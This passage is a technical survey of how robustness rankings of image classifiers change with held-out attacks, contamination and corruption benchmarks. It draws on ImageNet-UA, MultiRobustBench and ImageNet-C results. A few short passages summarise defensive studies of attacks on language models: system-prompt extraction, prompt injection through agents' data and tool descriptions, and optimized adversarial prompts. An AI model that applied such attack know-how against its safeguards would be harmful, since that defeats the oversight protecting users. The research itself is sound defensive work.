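In Kang and colleagues' 2019 results, the average score over the six held-out attacks (mUAR) fell as the L∞ training size grew from 4 to 16. Nearly all of that drop came between 8 and 16, where mUAR fell from 42.2 to 37.5 while the score against L∞ noise (UAR) rose from 82.6 to 89.1.

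The problem appears even with a closely related attack. The score against L2 noise fell by 12 points, from 72.0 to 60.0, while the score against L∞ noise rose by 6.5. Kang and colleagues suggest that with large training sizes the network fits L∞ distortions at the expense of other attacks. Some of the loss may reflect a general drop in accuracy, which also fell on unaltered pictures, from 79.8% to 74.5%.

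The new order is much harder to overturn than the old one. The model trained at size 8 leads by an average of 4.7 points over six attacks, or 28.2 points in total. Adding the L∞ score as a seventh would reduce that total by 6.5 points and leave the model ahead by an average of 48.0 to 44.9.

### Six defences on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ noise, L2 noise, the warping attack StAdv and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. Six of the defences they tested, including TRADES and manifold regularization, used neither StAdv nor ReColorAdv in training. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when an attack changes its output. Manifold regularization penalises a network when small random changes to a picture alter which of the network's internal units are active, and it uses no adversarial examples.

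The ranks and squared differences below are calculated from the published accuracies, with the union taken over all four attacks.

| Training | L∞ accuracy, % (rank) | Union accuracy, % (rank) | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, L∞ noise | 52.5 (1) | 4.6 (4) | 9 |
| Adversarial training, L∞ noise | 49.0 (2) | 1.0 (6) | 16 |
| Adversarial training, L2 noise | 39.5 (3) | 4.0 (5) | 4 |
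| Manifold regularization | 36.8 (4) | 21.2 (3) | 1 |
| PAT-self | 30.2 (5) | 21.9 (2) | 9 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 28.7 (6) | 27.8 (1) | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 64. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx -0.83$$

The two rankings are nearly opposite, but with only six defences this is modest evidence of a general pattern. Two random rankings of six defences would have a correlation at least this far from zero about 6% of the time.

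The correlation also depends on which networks are included, and is about +0.46 across all twelve in the table. The six added here are an undefended network and five trained on StAdv, ReColorAdv or all four attacks. Several of them do badly on both measures, which raises the correlation. L∞ accuracy can therefore help distinguish a defended network from an undefended one but still be a poor way to choose among defences.

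In an unweighted mean over the L∞ and L2 attacks, the L2-trained network ranks first of six at 43.7% and PAT-AlexNet ranks last at 31.0%. Adding StAdv to the mean moves PAT-AlexNet to first, at 42.2%. Adding ReColorAdv as well does not change the order further.

### Average and worst case in MultiRobustBench

The top-ranked models can also change with the summary score, even when the set of attacks stays the same. In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues found that the top three models by worst-case competitiveness ratio rank fourth to sixth by average competitiveness ratio.

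The three models that rank highest by worst-case performance have about 72% accuracy on unaltered pictures, the lowest of all sixteen models, while the three that rank highest by average performance have 81 to 92%.

A new attack could change the worst-case ranking more easily than the average ranking. The leader by average is 2.32 points ahead of the second model over 181 tests, a total of about 420 points. A new attack type would add 20 tests, one for each attack size, so the second model would need an average lead of more than 21 points on them to move ahead. In the worst-case ranking, a low result on one of those 20 tests would be enough to move the leader down.

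The worst-case leaders are also close together, with ratios of 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47. If the reference network had 70% accuracy on the deciding test, first and second place would differ by about 18 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Dividing the lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy reversed the order of these three, while the equivalent change to the average ratio kept its top three in order.

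### Which additions reorder most

When models are ranked by their plain mean accuracy across attacks, an attack has the most influence if the models' accuracies under it are far apart. The accuracies of the six CIFAR-10 defences ranged from 4.8 to 64.5% under StAdv, but only from 53.5 to 71.0% under ReColorAdv. A wide spread changes the ranking only if the attack puts the models in a different order; otherwise it just widens the existing gaps. StAdv reordered the defences because those with the highest accuracy under L∞ noise had the lowest accuracy under StAdv's warping.

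The ten models in the main ImageNet-UA results also vary more in accuracy under JPEG (0.0 to 52.6%) than under Pixel (0.3 to 17.2%). Dropping Pixel does not change the ranking, but dropping JPEG moves the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base from third to fifth and swaps two adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

That swap matters for Kaufmann and colleagues' recommendation of L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training, one of the benchmark's main conclusions. On ImageNet, their L2-trained ResNet-50 scores 13.9% and the L∞-trained one 10.0%. Without JPEG, the L2-trained network scores 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. The L2-trained network's whole advantage on ImageNet therefore comes from JPEG, the core attack most similar to the noise it was trained on.

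The recommendation has better support on the 100-class subset, where the L2-trained network leads 25.0% to 17.5%. JPEG alone could explain this lead only if the L2-trained network were more than 60 points ahead under it, which seems unlikely. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is mixed. L2 training leads 45.8% to 41.5% in one comparison, but trails 51.2% to 51.5% with many more generated training images.

Adding a new kind of attack tests a ranking better than adding more versions of a familiar one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents, where pooling different benchmarks averages out advantages that remain when more tasks are added within one benchmark. By the same reasoning, testing a model on twenty sizes of L2 noise measures its robustness to L2 noise in detail but can't reveal that it is weak against warping.

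Rankings can also change when the attacker gains a new route. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 language-model agents under attacks through the data they read and through the descriptions of their tools. Ranking the agents by the more successful route instead of by the data route alone changed the order of 15 of the 78 pairs.

An attack that defeats nearly every model adds little to a plain mean, because all the accuracies are close to zero. It can have a large influence if the evaluator first divides each result by the standard deviation across models. *Beyond Accuracy* ranks classifiers by an overall score that scales results this way and combines adversarial robustness with other qualities. Replacing its milder attack with AutoAttack lowered mean robustness from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03.

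A few adversarially trained models still scored 0.6 to 0.7, roughly 20 standard deviations above the new mean. Robustness then dominated the overall score, and only adversarially robust models remained in the top five. The ranking on robustness alone changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two tests. Evaluators who standardize results should check how much the final ranking depends on a single metric.

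### Reporting how fragile a ranking is

The simplest check is to recalculate the ranking with each attack left out in turn and report each model's range of ranks. The last two columns below show these ranges, calculated from the ImageNet-UA accuracies. For the final column, the set of attacks also includes L∞ noise, which some of the models were trained on.

| Model | UA2, % | Rank | Ranks with one attack left out | Rank with L∞ noise added |
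|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 27.7 | 1 | 1–3 | 2 |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 25.8 | 2 | 1–2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 22.3 | 3 | 2–5 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 19.2 | 4 | 3–5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 17.7 | 5 | 4–6 | 6 |
| Swin-base | 15.2 | 6 | 6–7 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 13.9 | 7 | 5–8 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 10.0 | 8 | 7–8 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 6.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
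| ResNet-50 | 1.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

CutMix is a way of augmenting the training images. The last two places never change, but any of the top three models can come second. A paper could reasonably report that the L∞-trained ViT-base and DINOv2 are the two strongest models on this suite without ranking one above the other.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three checks on a claim that one model beats another. The mean difference should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across tasks, the leader should win more than 60% of tasks, and reversing the order should require removing more than 20% of tasks. On ten public leaderboards in various fields, more than half of the comparisons among top models failed at least one check. Adding similar tasks didn't lower the failure rates, which were about the same on a language benchmark with 57 subjects as with 7.

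The three checks give different results for the two earlier comparisons when applied to attacks instead of tasks. DINOv2 beats the ViT-base on five of eight attacks, or 62.5%, so it narrowly passes the second check. It fails the other two because the ratio is 0.09 and the order depends on one of the eight attacks. The ViT-base passes all three checks against the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base. The ratio is 0.67, the ViT-base wins on six of eight attacks, and the order stays the same when any three attacks are removed. The thresholds are conventions, so these numbers are more informative than whether a model passes or fails.

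Averaging ranks instead of accuracies limits the influence of an outlier such as Kaleidoscope. Among the ten models, DINOv2 has an average rank of 2.5 and the ViT-base 3.5, and DINOv2 stays ahead when either Kaleidoscope or Elastic is left out. But *Beyond Arrow* (2026) points out that with average ranks, adding a model can reverse the order of two others.

Suppose model A beats model B under three attacks and B beats A under two. Their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so A leads. Then a third model, C, is added, which comes last under the three attacks that A wins and between B and A under the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads although neither model has changed. Adding a model doesn't change the mean accuracies of the others, which is a reason to keep mean accuracy as the main score and use average rank as a check.

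A report on a new defence can show most of this in a few lines by giving the accuracy under every attack, the total lead $ng$ over the nearest rival, and the name of any attack whose removal would change the order. Authors should also say when they chose the attacks. A lead of 2 points over eight attacks is weak evidence, and it is weaker if the authors chose the eight after seeing the results.

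## Keeping attacks held out and avoiding contamination

A held-out score is informative only if the developers learned nothing from the test attacks. Developers can learn from an attack without training on it, for example by choosing settings that score well against it. Dai and colleagues account for this by defining a knowledge set, which contains the only attacks a learner may use in any part of choosing its model. A developer who stops training when accuracy under a test attack peaks therefore breaks the rule, even if training never used that attack.

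### Leaving out one family at a time

A leave-one-threat-out protocol holds out each family of attacks in turn:

1. Group the attacks into families, such as pixel noise, warping, recolouring and overlays.
2. Set one family aside, with all its variants and sizes.
3. Train on the other families, and use only those to choose the learning rate, the augmentations and the stopping point.
4. Fix the network and test it once on the family set aside.
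5. Start again from scratch with another family set aside, until every family has had its turn.

If $f_{-i}$ is the network developed without family $F_i$, the score over $m$ families is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Acc}(F_i, f_{-i})$$

Each term in the score comes from a different network, so the score describes a training method. A company would probably deploy a network trained on all the families, which would leave no family held out to test it on. Leaderboards rank finished networks, so they cannot rotate which family is held out and must use a fixed set of test attacks.

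Rotation also takes a lot of compute. Four families with three training runs each require 12 runs of adversarial training before any tuning. Kang and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet classes because adversarial training is so compute-intensive.

Detectors take less compute to retrain, and several recent papers on them rotate which attack family is held out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which recognises attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Each round excluded one of four attack families from both training and validation. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average, with no false alarms. The four families are published attack methods with the same goal, so this is good evidence that AdvGuard transfers to a new method with that goal, but weaker evidence about attacks that differ more.

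*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found much less transfer among detectors of malicious network traffic. With thresholds set to give 1% false alarms, average detection over six left-out families ranged from 22.8% for a transformer to 76.2% for a random forest. The results also depended heavily on the random seed. The transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and 0.0% with each of the other four. A single run could have given either figure, so each round needs several training runs, and papers need to report the spread as well as the mean.

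### Close relatives of the test attack

Leaving out one attack is a weak test of robustness to unseen attacks if a similar attack stays in training. Elastic derives from StAdv, so a network trained on StAdv has already learned from warped images before it is tested on Elastic. The two JPEG attacks in MultiRobustBench change the same coefficients and differ only in the norm that limits the change.

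The ImageNet-100 results of Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how much training on a related attack can help. Their L2-trained network was 83% as accurate under L∞ noise, and 76% as accurate under JPEG attacks, as networks trained on those attacks. The corresponding figures for ReColorAdv and StAdv were only 45% and 35%.

The benefit may also run in only one direction. L2 training helped against JPEG, but the JPEG-trained network had just 1.8% accuracy under L2 noise. In the study of network traffic, every detector caught unseen DDoS attacks, which flood a target from many machines. The paper suggests this was because DoS attacks, a similar kind of flooding, were still in the training data. When DoS attacks were left out instead, the two neural detectors caught only 4% of them. An evaluator therefore has to check transfer both ways before treating two attacks as unrelated.

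*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) measures relatedness for random corruptions by checking whether robustness to one carries over to another. Two new corruptions, border and obstruction, had no overlap with any of the 15 in the ImageNet-C benchmark, which include noise, blur and fog. Robustness to ImageNet-C did not imply robustness to the new corruptions. A similar measure for attacks would need a network trained on each attack, and such networks have already been trained for MultiRobustBench and the first ImageNet-UA.

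Attacks with similar names or formulas can be less related than they seem. Elastic and StAdv both warp images, but in MultiRobustBench the network with the best result on Elastic was trained on L∞ noise, while the best on StAdv was trained on LPIPS-bounded images. It is still safer to keep the two in one family, because separating related attacks inflates the score. If they turn out to be unrelated, grouping them only makes the test harder.

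### Unequal hold-outs in the "unseen mean"

Laidlaw and colleagues summarize each network by its "unseen mean", the average accuracy over attacks it did not train on. Networks trained against different attacks are therefore scored on different attacks, so comparing their unseen means may be unfair.

On ImageNet-100, mean accuracy against unseen attacks is 31.5% for the L2-trained network and 46.4% for PAT-self, but the two means cover different attacks. The 31.5% matches an average over L∞, JPEG, StAdv, ReColorAdv and the Lagrangian LPIPS attack. The Lagrangian attack is the hardest in the study, and the L2-trained network has 0.5% accuracy under it. PAT-self was trained on a faster form of that attack, so its mean excludes it and includes L2 noise instead.

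The comparison is fairer on the four attacks that neither network trained on. The last three rows below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Attacks in the average | L2-trained, % | PAT-self, % | PAT-self's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published unseen mean | 31.5 | 46.4 | 14.9 |
| L∞, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv | 39.2 | 48.6 | 9.4 |
| L∞ and JPEG only | 51.4 | 49.0 | −2.4 |
| StAdv and ReColorAdv only | 27.0 | 48.2 | 21.2 |

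The unequal tests account for more than a third of PAT-self's published lead, so the published comparison overstates its advantage in that respect. But two of the four shared attacks are closely related to L2 noise, and the L2-trained network does slightly better on those. PAT-self leads by 21 points on warping and recolouring, an advantage that the published comparison understates.

The same thing happens on CIFAR-10. Manifold regularization uses no adversarial examples, so its unseen mean includes the Lagrangian attack, while PAT-self's does not. Manifold regularization's unseen mean is 36.2%, compared with 45.6% for PAT-self. On the four attacks that are unseen for both, manifold regularization averages 42.9%, and PAT-self's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 2.7.

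A simple remedy is to compare networks only on attacks that are held out for all of them. With many networks, few such attacks may remain. The ImageNet-100 table includes a network trained on each of the five attacks in the union score and two trained on LPIPS-bounded images, so no attack is held out for every network. Researchers then have to compare the networks in pairs.

Even StAdv and ReColorAdv are not fully held out from PAT-self, because the LPIPS-bounded pictures it trains on can include slight warping and recolouring. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the Lagrangian attack could fool a network on nearly every picture that L2 noise or StAdv could. Training on such a broad set is a legitimate way to make a network more robust, but a test on StAdv mostly measures whether that training worked on one of its special cases.

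### How test attacks leak into development

The most direct form of contamination is training on the test attacks, which is easy once their code is public. Tuning a defence on its test scores is harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a defence that are equally robust to attacks in general, but whose scores on the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the scores are normally distributed, the best version will score about 1.9 points above the average. This advantage is as large as the gap between the top two models in the main ImageNet-UA results, but it would disappear on new attacks.

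*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) contains a visible example of contamination. It compares two ways of detecting prompts built to make a language model misbehave, and tunes the detection threshold without the held-out attack family. However, the baseline method also has an adjustable window, and the paper reports whichever of five window lengths worked best on the held-out family. When the new method uses its standard setting, the baseline ties with it or leads by 0.01 to 0.02 in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The choice of window could explain that lead. Favouring the competing method in this way is cautious, but it would be misleading for developers to do the same for their own method.

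Augmentations, which are edits to training images, can also resemble a test attack. Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training with PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterns. On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy over the core attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%. Half of the core attacks also overlay something on the image, so resemblance may account for part of the gain. Comparing the gains on those attacks with the gains on the others would help test this.

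Guesses about resemblance can be wrong, though. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture over another, which seems closest to Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 0.0% to 0.1% under Kaleidoscope, but from 4.4% to 17.9% under Elastic.

Contamination can also build up across a research field. If many groups test on the same public attack suite and publish mainly the methods that score well, the published methods will be partly fitted to that suite, even if no single group tuned on it.

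Pretraining data are the hardest to check. A very large collection of web images will contain real snow, warped pictures, colour filters and glitched files, and may contain copies of the test photographs. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the largest ConvNeXt-V2 network in one comparison averaged 19.1% on the core attacks, against 10.6% for a first-generation network of the same size. The newer networks add a new normalization layer and self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures. The gain may well be real robustness, since a snowy photograph is very different from snow optimized to fool a particular network. But an evaluator who doesn't know what a network was trained on cannot say what was held out.

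### Measured overfitting to a reused benchmark

The clearest measurements come from random corruptions. Developers usually exclude the exact ImageNet-C corruptions from training. For example, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) notes that the edits in two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, do not overlap with those corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tested whether this precaution is enough.

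None of the networks had trained on motion blur. Those that had trained on geometric edits still did much better on blurred pictures than the baseline, while those that had trained on colour edits did not. The training overlaid edited copies of a picture, and shifted copies laid over each other look much like blur.

To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues describe each edit by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer. If $f(a)$ is this change for an augmentation $a$, and $f(c)$ the change for a corruption $c$, their distance is

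$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of the augmentations used in training. The formula takes the closest augmentation instead of the average one because rare examples can be enough. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which adds bright and dark specks, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with error for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

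Mintun and colleagues then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, adjusting their severity so that an ordinary network had about the same error on both sets. They fixed the selection procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. All seven augmented networks they tested on ImageNet had higher error on the new set than on ImageNet-C. The table shows five of them, and its last column is calculated from the published errors.

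| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C, % | Error on the new set, % | Share of the improvement that remained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, nearly matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new set it kept only an eighth of its improvement and fell behind AutoAugment. Five other robust networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new set is not simply harder.

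These figures also depend on which new corruptions the set contains. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely below the default network's 57.4%. But *The Many Faces of Robustness* found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. The two findings are compatible because ImageNet-C contains several kinds of blur.

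The experiment measures how far gains depend on similarity to the benchmark. It does not show whether developers tuned on ImageNet-C or used augmentations that happened to resemble it. The gains would probably shrink less on a typical new corruption, since Mintun and colleagues deliberately chose ones unlike those in ImageNet-C. An evaluator could apply the same design to attacks by writing some unlike the eight core attacks in ImageNet-UA and measuring how much of each defence's lead over an ordinary network remains.

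### The safeguards in ImageNet-UA

The first version of ImageNet-UA advises developers not to train on its six test attacks but encourages training on others. The test attacks need only be "not exactly identical" to those in training, which is a weak requirement. For example, L1 noise is one of the six, but developers may train on L2 and L∞ noise.

The 2023 version is stricter because it bans any use of the test attacks. It also provides eleven extra attacks that developers can use as something like a validation set, which gives them less reason to tune on the core scores. But several of the extra attacks resemble core attacks. Whirlpool and Klotski move pixels, as Elastic does, and Polkadot adds coloured circles where Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons. A developer who tunes on all eleven has therefore partly tuned on attacks similar to the test attacks. Mintun and colleagues make the same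 criticism of the validation corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C, and recommend validation and test sets that are unlike each other.

The ban also covers only particular attacks, not their families. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Kaufmann and colleagues evaluated were trained on StAdv, from which Elastic is derived. Leaving Elastic out of the average for those networks, and for any network compared with them, would remove this overlap.

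Nobody can enforce either rule while the attack code is public. An organizer could keep a few attacks secret and run them on submitted networks, which would prevent developers from training on them directly. But outsiders could then no longer check whether the secret attacks preserve the true label. Developers could also still tune on the scores by submitting repeatedly, so the organizer would have to limit submissions and replace the attacks periodically.

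### What recent papers hold out

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use "unseen" for very different degrees of novelty. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests new norms. It adapts 40 pretrained networks to six datasets with adversarial training on L∞ noise at 4/255, then measures accuracy on unaltered images, common corruptions, and L1, L2 and L∞ noise. However, two fifths of its 7,200 measurements are on unaltered images or the norm used in training. Five of the pretrained networks had already undergone adversarial training before the study, so what counts as unseen for them also depends on that earlier training.

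*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) studies robustness to L∞ noise of sizes not used in training. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks trained at sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 had 20.5, 28.7, 36.6 and 43.1% accuracy, respectively, under an attack of size 8/255. Training at half the test size lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points compared with training at the full size, so a nearby size is a mild test. A size between two training sizes should be easier to defend against than one beyond the largest training size.

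The paper's network takes the attack's size as an input and trains on all five sizes used in the main results, including zero, so those results are not a held-out test. The paper also reports that the network generalizes to unseen sizes. An evaluator testing such a network also has to withhold the attack's size from it, because a real attacker would not reveal it.

Detectors are often tested on new attack algorithms. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) compare a picture's position in two mathematical spaces and train a classifier to recognise the mismatches that attacks cause. The classifier was right on more than 95% of inputs for 12 of 13 attacks, and on 85.7% for Gaussian blur. The 13 attacks include PGD, Auto-PGD, a one-step gradient attack, Square Attack and AutoAttack, which contains Auto-PGD and Square Attack. Leaving just one of these five out of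 training would barely test transfer, since the others make the same kind of change. Attacks designed against the detector lowered its accuracy to between 84 and 90%, even though the attacker did not know the detector's secret key.

*Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) tests fake-face detectors at two levels of novelty. One protocol randomly assigns 50% of the attack methods to training, 20% to validation and 30% to testing. This keeps the attacks used for tuning separate from those used for training and testing, but a random split can put similar attacks in both training and testing. The other protocol trains on simpler attacks and tests on physical 3D attacks and faces made by generative models, which is much closer to holding out whole families of attacks.

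## How held-out attack scores relate to common corruptions

Testing a model on common corruptions takes much less compute than attacking it. ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark, has 75 corrupted versions of each picture, and each version needs one forward pass. The eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA take 740 search steps per picture at a single distortion size, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. If corruption scores ranked models in the same order as attack scores, evaluators could skip most of the attacks.

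### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott et al., 2020) describes four groups of these corruptions: noise, blur, weather, and digital changes such as lower contrast or JPEG compression. The corrupted images are fixed files, so every model is tested on the same ones.

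The usual summary is the mean corruption error (mCE). For a classifier $f$ and a corruption $c$, let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the error rate at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mCE is its average over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and a value above 100 means more errors than AlexNet makes. Under fog, for example, a standard ResNet-50 has an average error of 54.2% and AlexNet has 81.9%, which gives a corruption error of 66. The ResNet-50's mCE is 77.

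AlexNet serves the same purpose here as the specially trained networks in UAR, except that the ratio compares errors instead of accuracies. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives improvements more weight on corruptions that AlexNet handles well. Reducing the error by one percentage point lowers the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. Some papers therefore report plain average accuracy instead, or both.

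### Random snow and optimized snow

A corruption test draws the hidden variables $\delta$ of a distortion at random, while an attack searches for the worst ones. For one picture $x$ with label $y$, the two tests measure

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,\delta))=y\}\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,\delta))=y\}$$

Suppose that, for each picture, one in a thousand random snow patterns makes a model misclassify it. The model's accuracy is 99.9% under random snow but zero under an attack that always finds such a pattern.

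Gaussian noise can be much larger than the smallest adversarial change and still usually leave the prediction unchanged. If the boundary between two classes is flat near a picture and lies at an L2 distance $d$, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value pushes the picture across the boundary with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a CIFAR-10 picture with $d = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this probability is 16%, although the noise has a typical L2 length of about 5.5 and an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change of only 0.1.

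Measurements on real networks show a similar gap. Rusak and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures until a standard ResNet-50 made a mistake. The median L2 length of the noise at that point was 39.0. An optimized change with a length of 0.12 lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network from 75.2% to 41.1%.

Four distortions appear in both ImageNet-C and the core attacks of ImageNet-UA. The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with an L∞-trained one on each benchmark, using accuracies that Rusak and colleagues published for ImageNet-C and Kaufmann and colleagues published for ImageNet-UA. The two L∞-trained networks come from different teams.

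| Distortion | ImageNet-C, standard, % | ImageNet-C, L∞-trained, % | ImageNet-UA, standard, % | ImageNet-UA, L∞-trained, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 0.1 | 15.6 |
| Elastic | 45.2 | 45.4 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| JPEG | 53.4 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 |

Adversarial training helps under all four attacks. Under random versions of these attacks, it clearly helps on pixelation, helps slightly on JPEG, makes almost no difference on Elastic and hurts on snow. ImageNet-C snow is difficult because it is much heavier than the snow in ImageNet-UA. A standard ResNet-50 keeps 74.8% accuracy on ImageNet-UA snow when the flakes aren't optimized, so the difficulty there comes from optimizing them against the model.

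### Six models under both tests

Kaufmann and colleagues compared six ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C and on the paper's core attacks, with and without optimization. Three of the networks used augmentation without adversarial training: AugMix, DeepAugment, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The last column below is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Training | mCE (lower is better) | Accuracy, unoptimized attacks, % | Accuracy, optimized attacks (UA2), % | Share of accuracy left after the search, % |
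|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 | 5 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 | 25 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 | 32 |

When the models are ranked from lowest mCE to highest, the rank correlation with accuracy is about +0.89 for unoptimized attacks and −0.66 for optimized ones. The paper's text also links ImageNet-C performance to the unoptimized attacks, but the table's caption names the optimized attacks, which must be a mistake.

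Six models are too few for a precise estimate. Two random rankings of six models would have a correlation at least as far from zero as +0.89 about 3% of the time, and at least as far as −0.66 about 18% of the time. The negative correlation also depends entirely on the two adversarially trained networks. Among the other four, it is +0.2, and their UA2 scores are all below 5%. The data show that a large improvement on corruptions can come with almost no improvement against attacks, but not that resisting corruptions makes a model weaker against attacks.

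AugMix and L2 training show most clearly that a network with a better mCE can have a lower UA2. Compared with standard training, AugMix lowered mCE by 11.0 points and raised UA2 by only 1.9. L2 training raised both by 12.3 points, which is worse for mCE and better for UA2. A developer choosing between these two networks by mCE would pick the AugMix network, which has a quarter of the other's accuracy under attack. Combining augmentations didn't help either. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had a UA2 of 1.8%, although this combination was the strongest on ImageNet-C in the tests by Mintun and colleagues.

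Much of the adversarially trained networks' poor performance on random distortions comes from their lower accuracy on unaltered images. The L2-trained network classifies 56.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Under the unoptimized attacks, which distort images randomly, the L2-trained network keeps 77% of its accuracy and the standard network keeps 73%.

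### Whether adversarial training helps against corruptions

Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training makes a model better or worse on corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested published L∞-trained networks on ImageNet-C and found them substantially less accurate than standard networks. Average accuracy was 29.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 39.2% for a standard one. For the deeper ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%.

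Fog and contrast account for about half of the loss in both cases. Under fog, the adversarially trained ResNet-152 had 4.6% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for the standard network. Under reduced contrast, it had 9.3%, compared with 42.8%. Both corruptions shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences, which may be why its accuracy is so low under these corruptions.

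The ResNet-50's published accuracies correspond to an mCE of about 89, close to the 85.1 and 89.0 that Kaufmann and colleagues report for their adversarially trained networks.

However, Ford and colleagues reported in 2019 that L∞-trained networks did better than a standard one on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10, though they did much worse on some of the corruptions. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse overall.

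Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier studies had used existing robust networks without adjusting the distortion size used in training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of sizes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with an L∞ size of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. L2 training showed the same rise and fall:

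| L2 size in training | All 15 corruptions, % | Gaussian noise, % | Fog, % | Contrast, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 74.6 | 47.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

Kireev and colleagues confirm this part of Rusak and colleagues' finding, since accuracy under fog and contrast falls at every perturbation size, even the smallest. At small sizes, the gains on noise and several other corruptions are much larger than these losses. At large sizes, the losses grow and accuracy on unaltered pictures also falls, which lowers accuracy on almost everything else.

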